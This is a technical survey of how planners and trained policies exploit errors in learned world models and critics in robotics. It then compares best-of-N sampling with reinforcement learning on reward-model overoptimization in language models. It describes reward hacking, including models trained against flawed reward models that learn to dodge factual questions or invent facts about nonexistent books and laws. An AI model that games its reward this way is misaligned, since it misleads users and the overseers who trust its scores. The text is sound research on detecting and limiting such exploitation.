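MuZero's policy learns to copy the results of its search, so the two stay close. TD-MPC2 trains its policy to choose actions that the critic scores highly, and this policy performs much worse than the planner. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) compares TD-MPC2's policy with its planner and introduces BMPC, a variant whose policy imitates the planner.

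*Dream-MPC* tests both agents on 24 tasks, with three trained copies per task, and adds a third way of choosing actions. This method runs the policy in the model to get five action sequences, improves each with a single gradient step and executes the first action of the best one. It also penalizes sequences on which several critics disagree. It uses 15 model evaluations per decision, compared with 9,216 for MPPI. The HumanoidBench averages below leave out one task, Reach, because its returns are in the thousands and would dominate the averages.

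| Trained agent | Benchmark | Policy alone | MPPI planner | Dream-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | DeepMind Control, return | 367 | 657 | 433 |
| TD-MPC2 | HumanoidBench, return | 34 | 150 | 40 |
| TD-MPC2 | Meta-World, success | 38% | 67% | 62% |
| BMPC | DeepMind Control, return | 706 | 711 | 725 |
| BMPC | HumanoidBench, return | 187 | 289 | 377 |
| BMPC | Meta-World, success | 83% | 58% | 79% |

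TD-MPC2 scores much higher when it plans with a full search than when it uses its policy alone, so any harm from exploiting model errors is smaller than the benefit of planning. Dream-MPC, which makes only small corrections to the policy's actions, gains much less from the same policy on two of the three benchmarks because it stays close to the policy's weak behavior. With BMPC's stronger policy, Dream-MPC does better than the full search on all three. On Meta-World, the full search does worse than BMPC's policy alone, though this could be chance because there were so few training runs.

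Starting from the policy is essential on some tasks. When the gradient-based search started from 512 random action sequences instead and took five steps, its return fell from 531 to 7 on a humanoid running task, but only from 596 to 554 on Acrobot. The humanoid has 24 action dimensions and Acrobot has one, so the search may have failed on the humanoid because the random starts missed every good plan, not because it exploited errors in the model.

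Acrobot is also the only task on which *Dream-MPC* tests directly for exploitation, so the small gap it found there between predicted and actual return is narrow evidence. The test used a version of the method built on Dreamer, with five candidates, one gradient step and a 15-step horizon. It did not include a longer search in the same model, or the policy acting alone. A light search that stays close to its policy has little opportunity to exploit errors in the model. The paper also notes that models of other tasks may be less accurate.

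### When the planner collects the data

A weak policy can harm the whole agent even if it never acts alone. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared TD-MPC2's estimates of its policy's value with the returns the policy earned over 100 episodes. The overestimate was 15% for a simple hopping robot and 231% for a trotting dog. For a humanoid with 61 action dimensions, it was 746% on a course of slopes and 2,159% on a running task.

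These figures measure how much the critic overrates a trained policy that does no search. The policy learns to take the actions that the critic scores highest, including those it overrates. If the policy controlled the robot during training, the robot would fall over and the critic would learn from the fall. But the planner controls the robot and usually avoids those actions, so the training data seldom include the falls that would correct the critic.

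Lin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that looks one step ahead in a small world with two end states, one of which the critic overrates. From one starting point, the agent goes to the better end state, so it never corrects the critic's error about the other. From a different starting point, the same error leads it to the worse end state. An agent that followed only the critic would go to the overrated state at once and correct the error.

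Bootstrapping then spreads the inflated estimates to other states, and the planner uses the same critic to score the end of every plan. Lin and colleagues prove that planning $H$ steps ahead reduces the agent's reliance on the critic by at least a factor of $\gamma^{H-1}$, compared with a policy that follows the critic directly. At a discount factor of 0.99 and three steps, this factor is 0.98, so the guaranteed reduction is only 2%.

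Their remedy moves the policy toward the planner. The policy now maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) + \beta\log\mu(a\mid s)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of actions that the planner used when collecting the data. The second term encourages exploration, and the new third term penalizes actions that the planner was unlikely to take. The critic's estimates moved much closer to real returns on all four tasks, and the average return across 13 humanoid tasks more than doubled. On the two tasks where Lin and colleagues tried it, a policy that ignored the critic and only imitated the recorded actions did nearly as well. This suggests that staying close to the data mattered more than the exact form of the penalty.

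A check in *Dream-MPC* only partly confirms this explanation. On a dog-running task, TD-MPC2 overestimated returns early in training, though by less than Lin and colleagues found, and underestimated them by the end. When the agent was trained without planning, its value errors were small, as the explanation predicts. But it performed worse, and its critic greatly underestimated the value of actions from BMPC's better policy, probably because its training data didn't include them. Collecting data with the policy instead of the planner can therefore make a critic more accurate about that policy but leave it inaccurate about better actions.

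More recently, *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) also makes the planner more cautious. It builds on Lin and colleagues' agent, but lowers the critic's score for the end of a plan when several critics disagree about that score. It also trains the critic on more observed rewards and trains the policy to imitate the planner's most successful episodes. Together, these changes raised the return from 98 to 387 on a difficult balancing task and from 199 to 466 on a hurdles course. But on humanoid running, the return fell from 852 to 658, with large differences between runs.

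### Letting the planner override the policy

Another approach is to use the planner's action only when the model predicts a clear advantage over the policy's. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Second Thoughts*, add such a planner to R2-Dreamer, whose actor trains in imagination. The planner searches with MPPI and selects a plan. The agent then scores this plan again with four new random rollouts in the model, and does the same for the sequence the actor would choose. It executes the plan's first action only if

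$$\bar G_{\text{plan}} - \bar G_{\pi} > 2 s_\pi,$$

where $\bar G_{\text{plan}}$ and $\bar G_\pi$ are the two average predicted returns and $s_\pi$ is the standard deviation of the actor's predicted return across its rollouts. If the actor's sequence averages 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the plan has to average more than 11.

A plan may win the search partly because its random rollouts happened to go well. Scoring it again with new rollouts removes this source of the optimizer's curse, but the new rollouts still contain any error that the model makes every time, so the rule can't detect a consistent bias.

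Tran and Yu tested the planner and the actor from identical simulator states, with the same model. They took 500 decisions from each of 18 saved agents on five Meta-World tasks. Even after the second scoring, the model predicted that the plan would beat the actor in 91% of cases, but executing the planned action earned more in only 33%. Part of this difference probably comes from ties, which count against the plan and should be common when rewards are sparse. The planned action did better more often when its predicted advantage was larger relative to $s_\pi$, rising from 24% of cases in the lowest tenth to 42% in the highest.

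In a longer test, the researchers restored 1,800 states and ran the agents for 50 steps from each. The actor alone succeeded from 746 of these states and failed from the other 1,054. When the agent always followed the planner, it turned 25 failures into successes and 31 successes into failures, a net loss of 6. With the rule, it turned 44 failures into successes and 13 successes into failures, a net gain of 31. These changes are small, but they suggest that always following the planner added nothing overall to an actor trained in the same model.

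By contrast, planning greatly improved TD-MPC2's results. R2-Dreamer's actor has already trained to maximize predicted returns in its model, so a planner may find few real improvements, and a larger share of what it finds may be model errors. TD-MPC2's policy trains only against the critic, which leaves the planner much more to improve.

The agent uses the planner only while collecting training data, and the final evaluation tests the actor alone. On three precise manipulation tasks, the actor succeeded 53% of the time after training with the rule and 32% after training with unrestricted planning. R2-Dreamer, which has neither the planner nor the new method's exploration bonus, succeeded 8% of the time, so even unrestricted planning apparently produced useful training data. The rule helped on two of the tasks, including an assembly task where success rose from 29% to 75%. On the third, success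 was slightly lower with the rule (49% versus 53%).

### Distance from familiar behavior

All these results raise the possibility that an optimizer exploits its model mainly when it leaves familiar behavior, whether or not it searches before each action. The clearest evidence comes from Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control*. They trained a model on data from a successful agent, then planned with CEM, starting from either a plain Gaussian or a network that imitated the agent's typical movements without being given the current goal. They also ran each planner with the true simulator, which shows how much the model's errors lowered the returns. These are the returns for a four-legged robot.

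| Task | Candidates start from | True simulator | Learned model | Loss with the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking forward | Gaussian | 780 | 280 | 64% |
| Walking backward | Gaussian | 771 | 108 | 86% |
| Walking forward | Familiar movements | 1,291 | 1,222 | 5% |
| Walking backward | Familiar movements | 1,218 | 1,097 | 10% |

Both versions search before every action, with 2,000 samples and a 30-step horizon, but the learned model greatly reduces performance only when the search starts far from the data. This pattern didn't hold when the robot had to reach a series of target poses, where the learned model reduced performance only slightly from either starting point. On a humanoid robot, search from a Gaussian failed even with the true simulator, so model errors can't have been the main problem there. Byravan and colleagues report the best settings from a large sweep and don't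 compare predicted with actual returns.

TD-MPC2's policy also provides evidence about behavior without search. Its critic enormously overestimated the policy's value when the policy chose actions that were rare in the data, and did so much less after the penalty kept the policy close to the actions in the data. Byravan and colleagues found a related problem on their target-pose tasks. When the planner helped collect data, the complete agent learned faster, but its policy alone performed no better than one trained without a planner. They solved this by also training the policy to imitate the recorded actions. The earlier method POPLIN also trained policies to propose actions for a planner and to replace it, though Byravan and colleagues note that it was tested only on simple tasks.

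A formula that Byravan and colleagues use in policy training shows how an anchor limits exploitation. If an optimizer maximizes the estimated return but may move only a limited distance from a policy $\pi$, its best new policy is

$$q(a\mid s) \propto \pi(a\mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\eta},$$

where a smaller $\eta$ lets the optimizer move further. Suppose there are two equally good actions, the critic overrates one of them by 2 points, and $\eta$ is 1. If $\pi$ gives both actions the same probability, the new policy takes the overrated one 88% of the time. If $\pi$ takes it only 0.1% of the time, the new policy takes it 0.7% of the time. The same calculation applies if the unfamiliar action really is 2 points better, so an anchor suppresses discoveries as well as errors.

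The training data for the model and the critic must also cover the actions of the policy used as the anchor. MuZero's policy learns from the same search that chooses its real moves, so staying near the policy also keeps the search near the training data. In TD-MPC2, the policy can drift away from the planner's data, so a search that stayed near the policy could stay near actions that the critic overrates.

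None of these studies measures overestimation for a planner and a policy at the same distance from the data. Researchers could measure this with one frozen model and critic by giving the planner and the policy the same penalty for unfamiliar actions and varying its strength. If distance is the main cause of exploitation, overestimation should be similar for the two whenever their actions are equally unfamiliar. If it is still larger for the planner, the cause must be that the planner optimizes separately for each state.

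## Evidence from language models: picking the best of many answers against training on the score

Language-model researchers have already run a version of the frozen-model test. They train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, freeze it, and optimize against it in two ways. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, so it runs a new search for every prompt, as a decision-time planner does. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights until high-scoring answers become likely, and the trained model then answers each prompt in a single attempt. Best-of-N leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes it as a way of using more computation when answering.

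The parallel is imperfect because only the scorer is learned. A robot's model has to predict what a push will do, but a language model's answer is just the text it wrote. No predicted states can be wrong, so errors cannot compound from step to step. The reward model introduces error only once, when it scores the finished answer.

### The distance from the starting model

Researchers usually measure how strongly a method has optimized by the KL divergence between the optimized model $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_0$,

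$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the optimized model always gives an answer that the starting model gives once in 1,000 attempts, the distance is $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats.

For best-of-N, the distance follows from N alone. Assume that no two answers have the same score, and let $u$ be the share of the starting model's answers that a given answer outscores. For a random answer, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of N answers has a $u$ below some value $v$ only if all N do, which has probability $v^N$, so its density is $Nu^{N-1}$. This density is also the factor by which best-of-N raises the probability of an answer at that rank. The average of $\ln u$ for the best of N answers is $-1/N$, so

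$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln(Nu^{N-1})\big] = \ln N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For N = 10 this gives 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats, and for N = 1,000 it gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. Sampling a hundred times as many answers therefore increases the distance only about fourfold.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that the formula is an upper bound when answers can tie or repeat. A model that gives one of two answers with equal probability cannot move further than $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many times we sample it. Reinforcement learning has no such formula, so researchers estimate its distance using the trained model's answers.

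### A large reward model in place of people

Later comparisons follow a design that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold score. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-N and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The gold score measures how much of each gain in the proxy score was real, although the gold model itself may differ from human judgment.

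With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold score with

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\ln d).$$

The coefficients depend on the proxy's size and training data. A larger $\beta$ means the score starts to fall sooner. The best-of-N curve was chosen using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats from the starting model.

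Setting the derivatives to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-N and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Under these curves, best-of-N loses its entire gain when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times. If the peak came at N = 1,000, best-of-N would need about 50 billion answers per prompt to lose its gain, which is more than most people would ever sample and far outside the range that anyone has tested.

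One example from the paper shows an overrated answer. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The highest out of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model.

### Three ways to hold the comparison fixed

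Best-of-N usually exploits the reward model more than reinforcement learning does at the same distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N both to raise the gold score and to lower it.

A newer experiment gave mostly similar results. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) paired two language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, from the Qwen and Llama families, with a reward model from each family. Two reward models with 8 billion parameters supplied the gold score. For best-of-N, they drew 256 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. For reinforcement learning, they trained each pairing three times for 600 steps, with a small penalty on KL divergence. The table gives the share of the gain in proxy score that the gold score did not match. A negative share means the gold score rose by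 more than the proxy score.

| Language model and reward model | Best-of-N at 4 nats | Reinforcement learning at 4 nats | Reinforcement learning after 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with Qwen | 24% | 14% | 41% |
| Qwen with Llama | 28% | −14% | 43% |
| Llama with Qwen | 37% | 45% | 61% |
| Llama with Llama | 34% | 17% | 66% |

At 4 nats, which takes about 150 answers per prompt, a smaller share of the gain was real for best-of-N than for training in three of the four pairings. But training ended between 112 and 261 nats from the starting model, and by then a smaller share of its gain was real than of best-of-N's at 4 nats in every pairing. The gold score during training mostly leveled off instead of collapsing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. With best-of-N, the gold score didn't start to fall up to N = 256.

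Distance is a poor measure of optimization, though, because a model can move a long way without affecting either score. Suppose training makes a model always choose one of two equally common spellings. Each such word adds 0.69 nats, so ten of them in an answer move the model 6.9 nats from its starting point, further than best-of-1,000 does. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning may look less exploitative at a given distance partly because much of that distance comes from changes that affect neither score.

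The proxy score is a better basis for comparison, since both methods optimize it. Comparing the methods at equal proxy score corresponds to the comparison at equal predicted return required in the robot version of the test. Gao and colleagues found the two methods much more alike on this basis. For small gains in proxy score, reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores, so it exploited the reward model more, but it reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-N.

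At equal computation, the answer depends on how many prompts there are. Each of Wang and colleagues' training runs generated 600 × 64 × 8 = 307,200 answers. Spent on best-of-N, the same number would give 256 answers to each of 1,200 prompts. With 100,000 prompts to answer, best-of-N could afford only about four answers each, counting the one answer per prompt that the trained model would also have to write. Best-of-4 moves just 0.64 nats, so it would exploit the reward model very little, and gain very little too. With only ten prompts it could draw about 30,000 answers for each, and its choices would include many more of the reward model's rare errors. (This ignores the cost of updating the weights, which makes an answer during training more expensive.)

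Extra computation also moves the two methods different distances from the original model. Doubling N adds at most 0.69 nats of KL divergence, while Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples it. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) extrapolates that, for writing programs that draw pictures, sampling would catch up with a model trained for up to 1,000 steps only at 1 million to 100 million samples per prompt, compared with 100 to 1,000 in earlier work on mathematics. These sample counts are based on how high the score gets, not on how much of it reflects real quality.

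### Why training differs from its own ideal

In theory, best-of-N and reinforcement learning should behave almost identically. If reinforcement learning could find the best answer distribution for each prompt under a KL penalty, it would reweight the starting model's answers exponentially by their proxy scores, as in Byravan and colleagues' formula for an optimizer that must stay near a given policy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compared this ideal with a variant of best-of-N in which the number of answers is drawn from a Poisson distribution. With scores rescaled to be uniform between 0 and 1, the variant reached the same average proxy score with a KL divergence from the starting model at most 0.007 nats greater than the ideal's.

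Ordinary best-of-N is nearly as close to the ideal. The best of 10 answers outscores 91% of the starting model's answers on average. Its distribution is 1.403 nats from the starting model's, compared with 1.398 nats for the ideal distribution with the same average score. Both put most of their probability on the same few top-scoring answers, so they must exploit the reward model to nearly the same extent.

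The same similarity appears in the experiments of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. With both best-of-N and the ideal distribution, the highest gold score a proxy could deliver grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons in its training data, and the formula fitted both about equally well. But they trained no policy, and computed the ideal distribution by reweighting the sampled answers.

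So the large difference between real training and best-of-N in Gao and colleagues' results must come largely from how training optimizes the objective, not from the objective alone. Training uses one network for all prompts, runs for a limited number of steps, and makes some changes unrelated to the score. In the terms used for robots, the difference comes from amortization, which may help or harm.

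### The number of answers beyond which quality falls

Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold as the amount of optimization beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-N on a given prompt, they prove that the expected true reward changes direction at most once as N grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. An imperfect reward model therefore doesn't guarantee an eventual decline. Their method for finding the best N needs examples with known true rewards.

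Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show how the best N depends on the reward model's accuracy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the starting model's answers, $R$ the maximum reward, and $C$ a measure of how rarely the starting model gives answers as good as those of some better policy. Up to a constant factor, and once N is large enough, best-of-N falls short of that policy by at most

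$$\frac{R\,C\ln(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon.$$

Sampling more answers makes it more likely that one of them is good, which reduces the first term. It also exposes more of the reward model's errors, which increases the second. To see where $\sqrt N$ comes from, let $w$ be the factor by which best-of-N changes an answer's probability. This factor averages 1 over the starting model's answers and never exceeds N, so the average of $w^2$ is at most N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error in the chosen answers is at most $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$.

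The two terms balance when N is proportional to $(RC\ln(R/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$. Ignoring the logarithm, cutting the reward model's error to one-eighth therefore justifies sampling four times as many answers.

For normal errors, the optimizer's curse grows with about the square root of $\ln N$, which is far slower than $\sqrt N$. Huang and colleagues prove that growth with $\sqrt N$ can happen, because a small average error can hide a large error in a rare answer. Suppose the starting model gives a worthless answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model gives that answer the highest score, 1 point too high. If every other score is right, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Best-of-100 returns the worthless answer 1% of the time, but best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time.

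Searching at decision time need not carry this risk. Huang and colleagues designed an alternative to best-of-N in which the probability of accepting an answer depends on how far its score exceeds a threshold. A setting separate from N caps how much more likely any answer can become, so the method's guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the alternative kept its gains. Even a method that searches afresh each time can therefore use more computation without optimizing harder against the reward model.

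A KL penalty in training provides no such cap. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to 10% adds only 1.06 nats of KL divergence, less than best-of-10 does, although best-of-10 returns that answer at most once in 100,000 attempts. A trained model can therefore stay close to its starting point in KL divergence and still rely heavily on a rare error, if the error turns up during training.

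### Random and systematic errors in the score

How a scoring error affects training depends on whether the error recurs. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested this on GSM8K with a 1-billion-parameter language model. The scorer was a program that checks an answer against the known solution, and Hou degraded it in two ways. One version reversed 10% of its verdicts at random. The other checked only whether the answer had the required format. Hou used each degraded version to select the best of 32 answers to each of 512 problems, and as the reward in two training runs of 80 steps. The percentages in brackets show how much of the gain from a correct checker remained.

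| Checker | Accuracy with best-of-32 | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.9% | 18.3% |
| Correct | 77.2% | 44.4% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% (57%) | 42.1% (91%) and 45.9% (106%) |
| Format only | 21.3% (about 1%) | 26.0% (30%) and 22.5% (16%) |

The random errors did not measurably harm training, but they removed almost half of the gain from best-of-32. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts, and the checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Right answers that pass then make up 18% of all attempts, and wrong answers that pass make up 8%. Only 69% of accepted answers are right, and drawing more answers doesn't change that. In training, right answers receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, so over many attempts the model learns to produce right answers more often.

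Averaging didn't help when the checker rewarded format alone. The trained model produced the required format 97% of the time, but its accuracy rose only slightly. The toy case with 100 states showed the same contrast. Isolated errors did not affect a uniform policy, but it exploited an error that occurred everywhere.

One caution is that Hou's random errors affect each verdict independently, whereas a frozen reward model that scores an answer wrongly gives it the same wrong score every time, so training can return to that answer and reinforce it. Another is that with 10% of verdicts reversed, best-of-32 kept less of its possible gain than training did but still ended with higher accuracy, although the two used different sets of problems and best-of-32 had the checker's help when answering.

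Wang and colleagues trained language models against learned reward models that made systematic errors. Their Llama reward model scored answers that displayed diligence above answers that gave the facts. After training against it, the two language models left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, typically explaining how to look the answer up. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, and models trained against it invented facts about nonexistent books, laws and towns in 97% and 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95%.

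Best-of-N can choose such answers only if the starting model already writes them. In the pairing of Qwen with Qwen, extra formatting accounted for 35% of the unreal gain by the end of training, but none of it with best-of-N. Wang and colleagues didn't test best-of-N on the factual questions, so it is unknown how often it would have chosen an evasive or invented answer. A better reward model reduced the problem for best-of-N too. Training the reward models on 80,000 comparisons instead of 5,000 cut the unreal share of the gain at N = 64 from 42% to 17%.

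### Which findings should carry over to world models

The contrast between random and systematic errors should carry over to world models, because it depends on averaging rather than on language. An actor trained in imagination should be less sensitive than a planner to errors that differ from one state to the next, but should learn to exploit errors that recur. World models probably make both kinds. On the Wall task, mislabeled positions made the model underestimate every movement by half. That error is systematic, so it resembles the format-only checker more than the random one.

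Accuracy on a fixed test set is also likely to be a poor guide in both fields. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories that another model judged. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered at once, but in seven of eight matched settings the judges that answered at once produced writers with a higher peak gold rating. With one reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating reached 803 and then fell to 501 as training continued. Similarly, robotics researchers found that a world model's validation loss dropped sharply while its planner failed no less often.

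Most planners are probably not limited in the way best-of-N is. Best-of-N draws every answer from a competent starting model and never makes any answer more than N times as likely as it was under that model. CEM starts from a broad Gaussian, in which most action sequences are poor. After a few rounds it can propose sequences that this Gaussian would practically never have produced, so neither the distance formula nor the cap of N applies. On Wall, extra rounds did more harm than extra candidates, an effect that best-of-N experiments can't reveal because best-of-N has only one round. Gradient-based planners can move even further from where they start. The closest robotic counterpart of best-of-N is a planner that samples a batch of sequences from a trained policy and picks one without refining it.

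The fitted curves and the distances at which quality peaks come from particular language models and reward models, and there is no reason to expect the same numbers for robots. Robots also face compounding model errors and critics that inflate their own value estimates, but they can replan from what they observe, which is not possible when writing a single answer.

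## What remains when the model is corrected or discarded

When engineers correct a model, a planner can use the corrected version at its next decision, but a trained policy keeps the behavior it learned by exploiting the model's errors until further training removes it. If they discard the model, the planner can no longer act, while the policy behaves as it did before.

### One exploit in two agents

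Suppose the robot's old model scored the hard pushes at the wall at 10 and the trip through the door at 9, and the corrected model lowers the pushes to 0. The planner's next search may still sample some pushes from its previous plan, but it soon drops them because they now score badly. After Tian and colleagues corrected the position labels and fine-tuned the model, their planner recovered in this way on the Wall task. Marino and colleagues' refining network also adjusted at once when they switched it to a new value estimate.

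How quickly the actor recovers once training resumes depends on how firmly it has learned to push. Let $p$ be the probability that the actor chooses the pushes over the door, and let $x = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds. A basic policy-gradient update changes $x$ in proportion to

$$\frac{d\hat J}{dx} = p(1-p)(0-9) = -9\,p(1-p).$$

When the actor is almost certain to push, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and the updates are tiny. With a step size of 0.1, an actor that pushes 90% of the time needs about 15 updates to get down to 50%, while one that pushes 99.9% of the time needs about 1,100. So the more thoroughly training has reinforced an exploit, the longer it takes to remove. Many agents receive a bonus for random behavior, which speeds up removal by keeping $p$ away from 1. An outdated critic slows removal, because the actor's updates keep favoring the push until the critic learns the new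 values.

All this assumes that someone restarts training. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller, for example, learned movements that stopped fireballs in the learned model and kept making them in the real game, where they did nothing.

### Changing one reward

Neuroscientists test whether an animal plans by changing the value of a reward and watching whether its behavior adjusts. *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduces a similar test for learning agents, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The environment has two end points on opposite sides, T1 and T2. Reaching T1 earns 4 points and reaching T2 earns 2. Once the agent has learned this task thoroughly, the researchers cut the reward at T1 to 1. They then confine the agent to a small area around T1, where it experiences the new reward.

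The first experiment used a grid of 25 by 4 cells and a discount factor of 0.97. Since $0.97^{23}$ is just under one half, the agent should at first choose T1 unless it is at least 23 steps further away than T2. After the cut, which changes only one number, the agent should choose T2 unless T2 is at least 23 steps further away, so the best behavior reverses almost everywhere.

LoCA measures how long outdated behavior lasts rather than how readily an agent exploits errors, because heading for T1 was the right choice when the agent learned it. But an agent that still values T1 at 4 overrates it by 3 points, and the new information has to change the agent's behavior, just as a correction to the model would have to.

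In the last phase, the agent trains in the whole environment while the researchers regularly test whether it reaches T2 from the middle. The LoCA regret is the sum of the training steps, each weighted by the share of tests the agent is failing at the time. An agent that fails every test for 1,000 steps and none afterwards has a regret of 1,000. The table also gives the regret of agents that learned the new task from scratch. Sarsa learns the values of actions from experience, without a model.

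| Agent | Regret from scratch | Regret after the reward change |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model, replans fully at every step | 7,290 | 0 |
| Learned model, updates one state's value per step | 10,250 | 1,720 |
| Sarsa | 30,090 | 14,920 |

The agent that did full replanning switched to T2 without failing a test. Its regret stayed at zero even when it learned its model ten times more slowly, because it still finished learning the model before the tests began. Sarsa's stored values changed only as it revisited the states.

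In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues simplified the setup. They started tests from all over the environment, while still confining training to the area around T1, and checked only whether performance became nearly optimal. In a grid world where a quarter of moves went in a random direction, an agent adapted when it used its model to update the value of a randomly chosen state at each step, but not when it used the same amount of computation on its current state.

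The second agent, which had a model, did worse than Sarsa. It mostly moved back and forth between the two ends and earned nothing, while Sarsa kept walking to T1 and collected the 1 point there. Correcting only some of an agent's stored values can therefore do more harm than making no correction.

### Planners that stay out of date

A planner adapts quickly to a corrected model only if everything else it uses is corrected too. MuZero searches before every move, but it also relies on a critic and a policy prior learned earlier. Van Seijen and colleagues tested it on a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Its best LoCA regret was 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, so it adapted faster, but not immediately. Doubling the search from 50 to 100 simulations per move made little difference. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the critic, which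 MuZero updates with values computed only for states it visits. More search can't correct for this if most of the imagined paths end at one of the critic's old estimates.

A model can also store old behavior. Van Seijen and colleagues trained some models to predict where the agent would be several steps after an action. These predictions depend on the policy the agent was following at the time, because that policy chose the intermediate actions. After the reward change, regret was 1,680 with a one-step model, 24,870 with a two-step model and 34,770 with a five-step model. The five-step agent's regret was about the same as when it learned from scratch. The agents looked ahead with their models before acting, but the multi-step models still predicted outcomes under the old policy.

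Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a task where a two-joint arm reaches for one of two targets, and neither adapted when the reward changed. DreamerV2 trains an actor in imagination, but PlaNet has no policy network or critic and its model predicts one step at a time, so it ought to adapt easily. Both learn their models from a large store of past experience, most of which still recorded the old reward after the change. When the researchers emptied the store at the change, the model learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

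In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, the same group (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) avoided this dilemma by deleting the oldest records only from the neighborhood of each new one. A separate network, trained on early random behavior, identifies which states are neighbors. With the usual large replay buffer, DreamerV2's model predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1 after the change, although the true reward was 1. Since the reward at T2 is 2, even perfect optimization in this model would usually have led to the wrong target. With local forgetting, the prediction for T1 fell to about 1, the model retained what it had learned about T2, and both PlaNet and DreamerV2 reached nearly optimal performance.

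So the actor can adapt as well as the planner, even in places it hasn't revisited, as long as it keeps training in the corrected model. The experiment doesn't show what happens if training stops as soon as the model is corrected. In that case, DreamerV2's frozen actor would presumably keep heading for T1. The experiment also covers only reward changes in tasks that are easy to explore.

Continued training can also slow adaptation while the model is catching up. In *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022), agents were trained on one set of grid worlds and were then moved to another. An agent that learned its values partly from simulated experience adapted more slowly than one that planned at decision time. Alver and Precup had predicted this, because the old model keeps generating experience of the old tasks and the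 agent keeps learning from it.

### How a planner's exploit becomes permanent

A planner's mistakes normally last for one decision, but they last longer if its choices are used to train a policy, a process called distillation. Engineers often distill planners because planning is slow. *Model-Based Planning with Discrete and Continuous Actions* (Henaff, Whitney and LeCun, 2017) gives a simple example in which an agent must cross a grid to a goal without hitting obstacles.

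1. Record 10,000 episodes of random movement and train a model on them to predict the next state and the reward.
2. Draw a state from these recordings and use gradient-based planning in the model to find an action sequence with a high predicted reward.
3. Save each planned action together with the state in which the model predicts the agent will take it.
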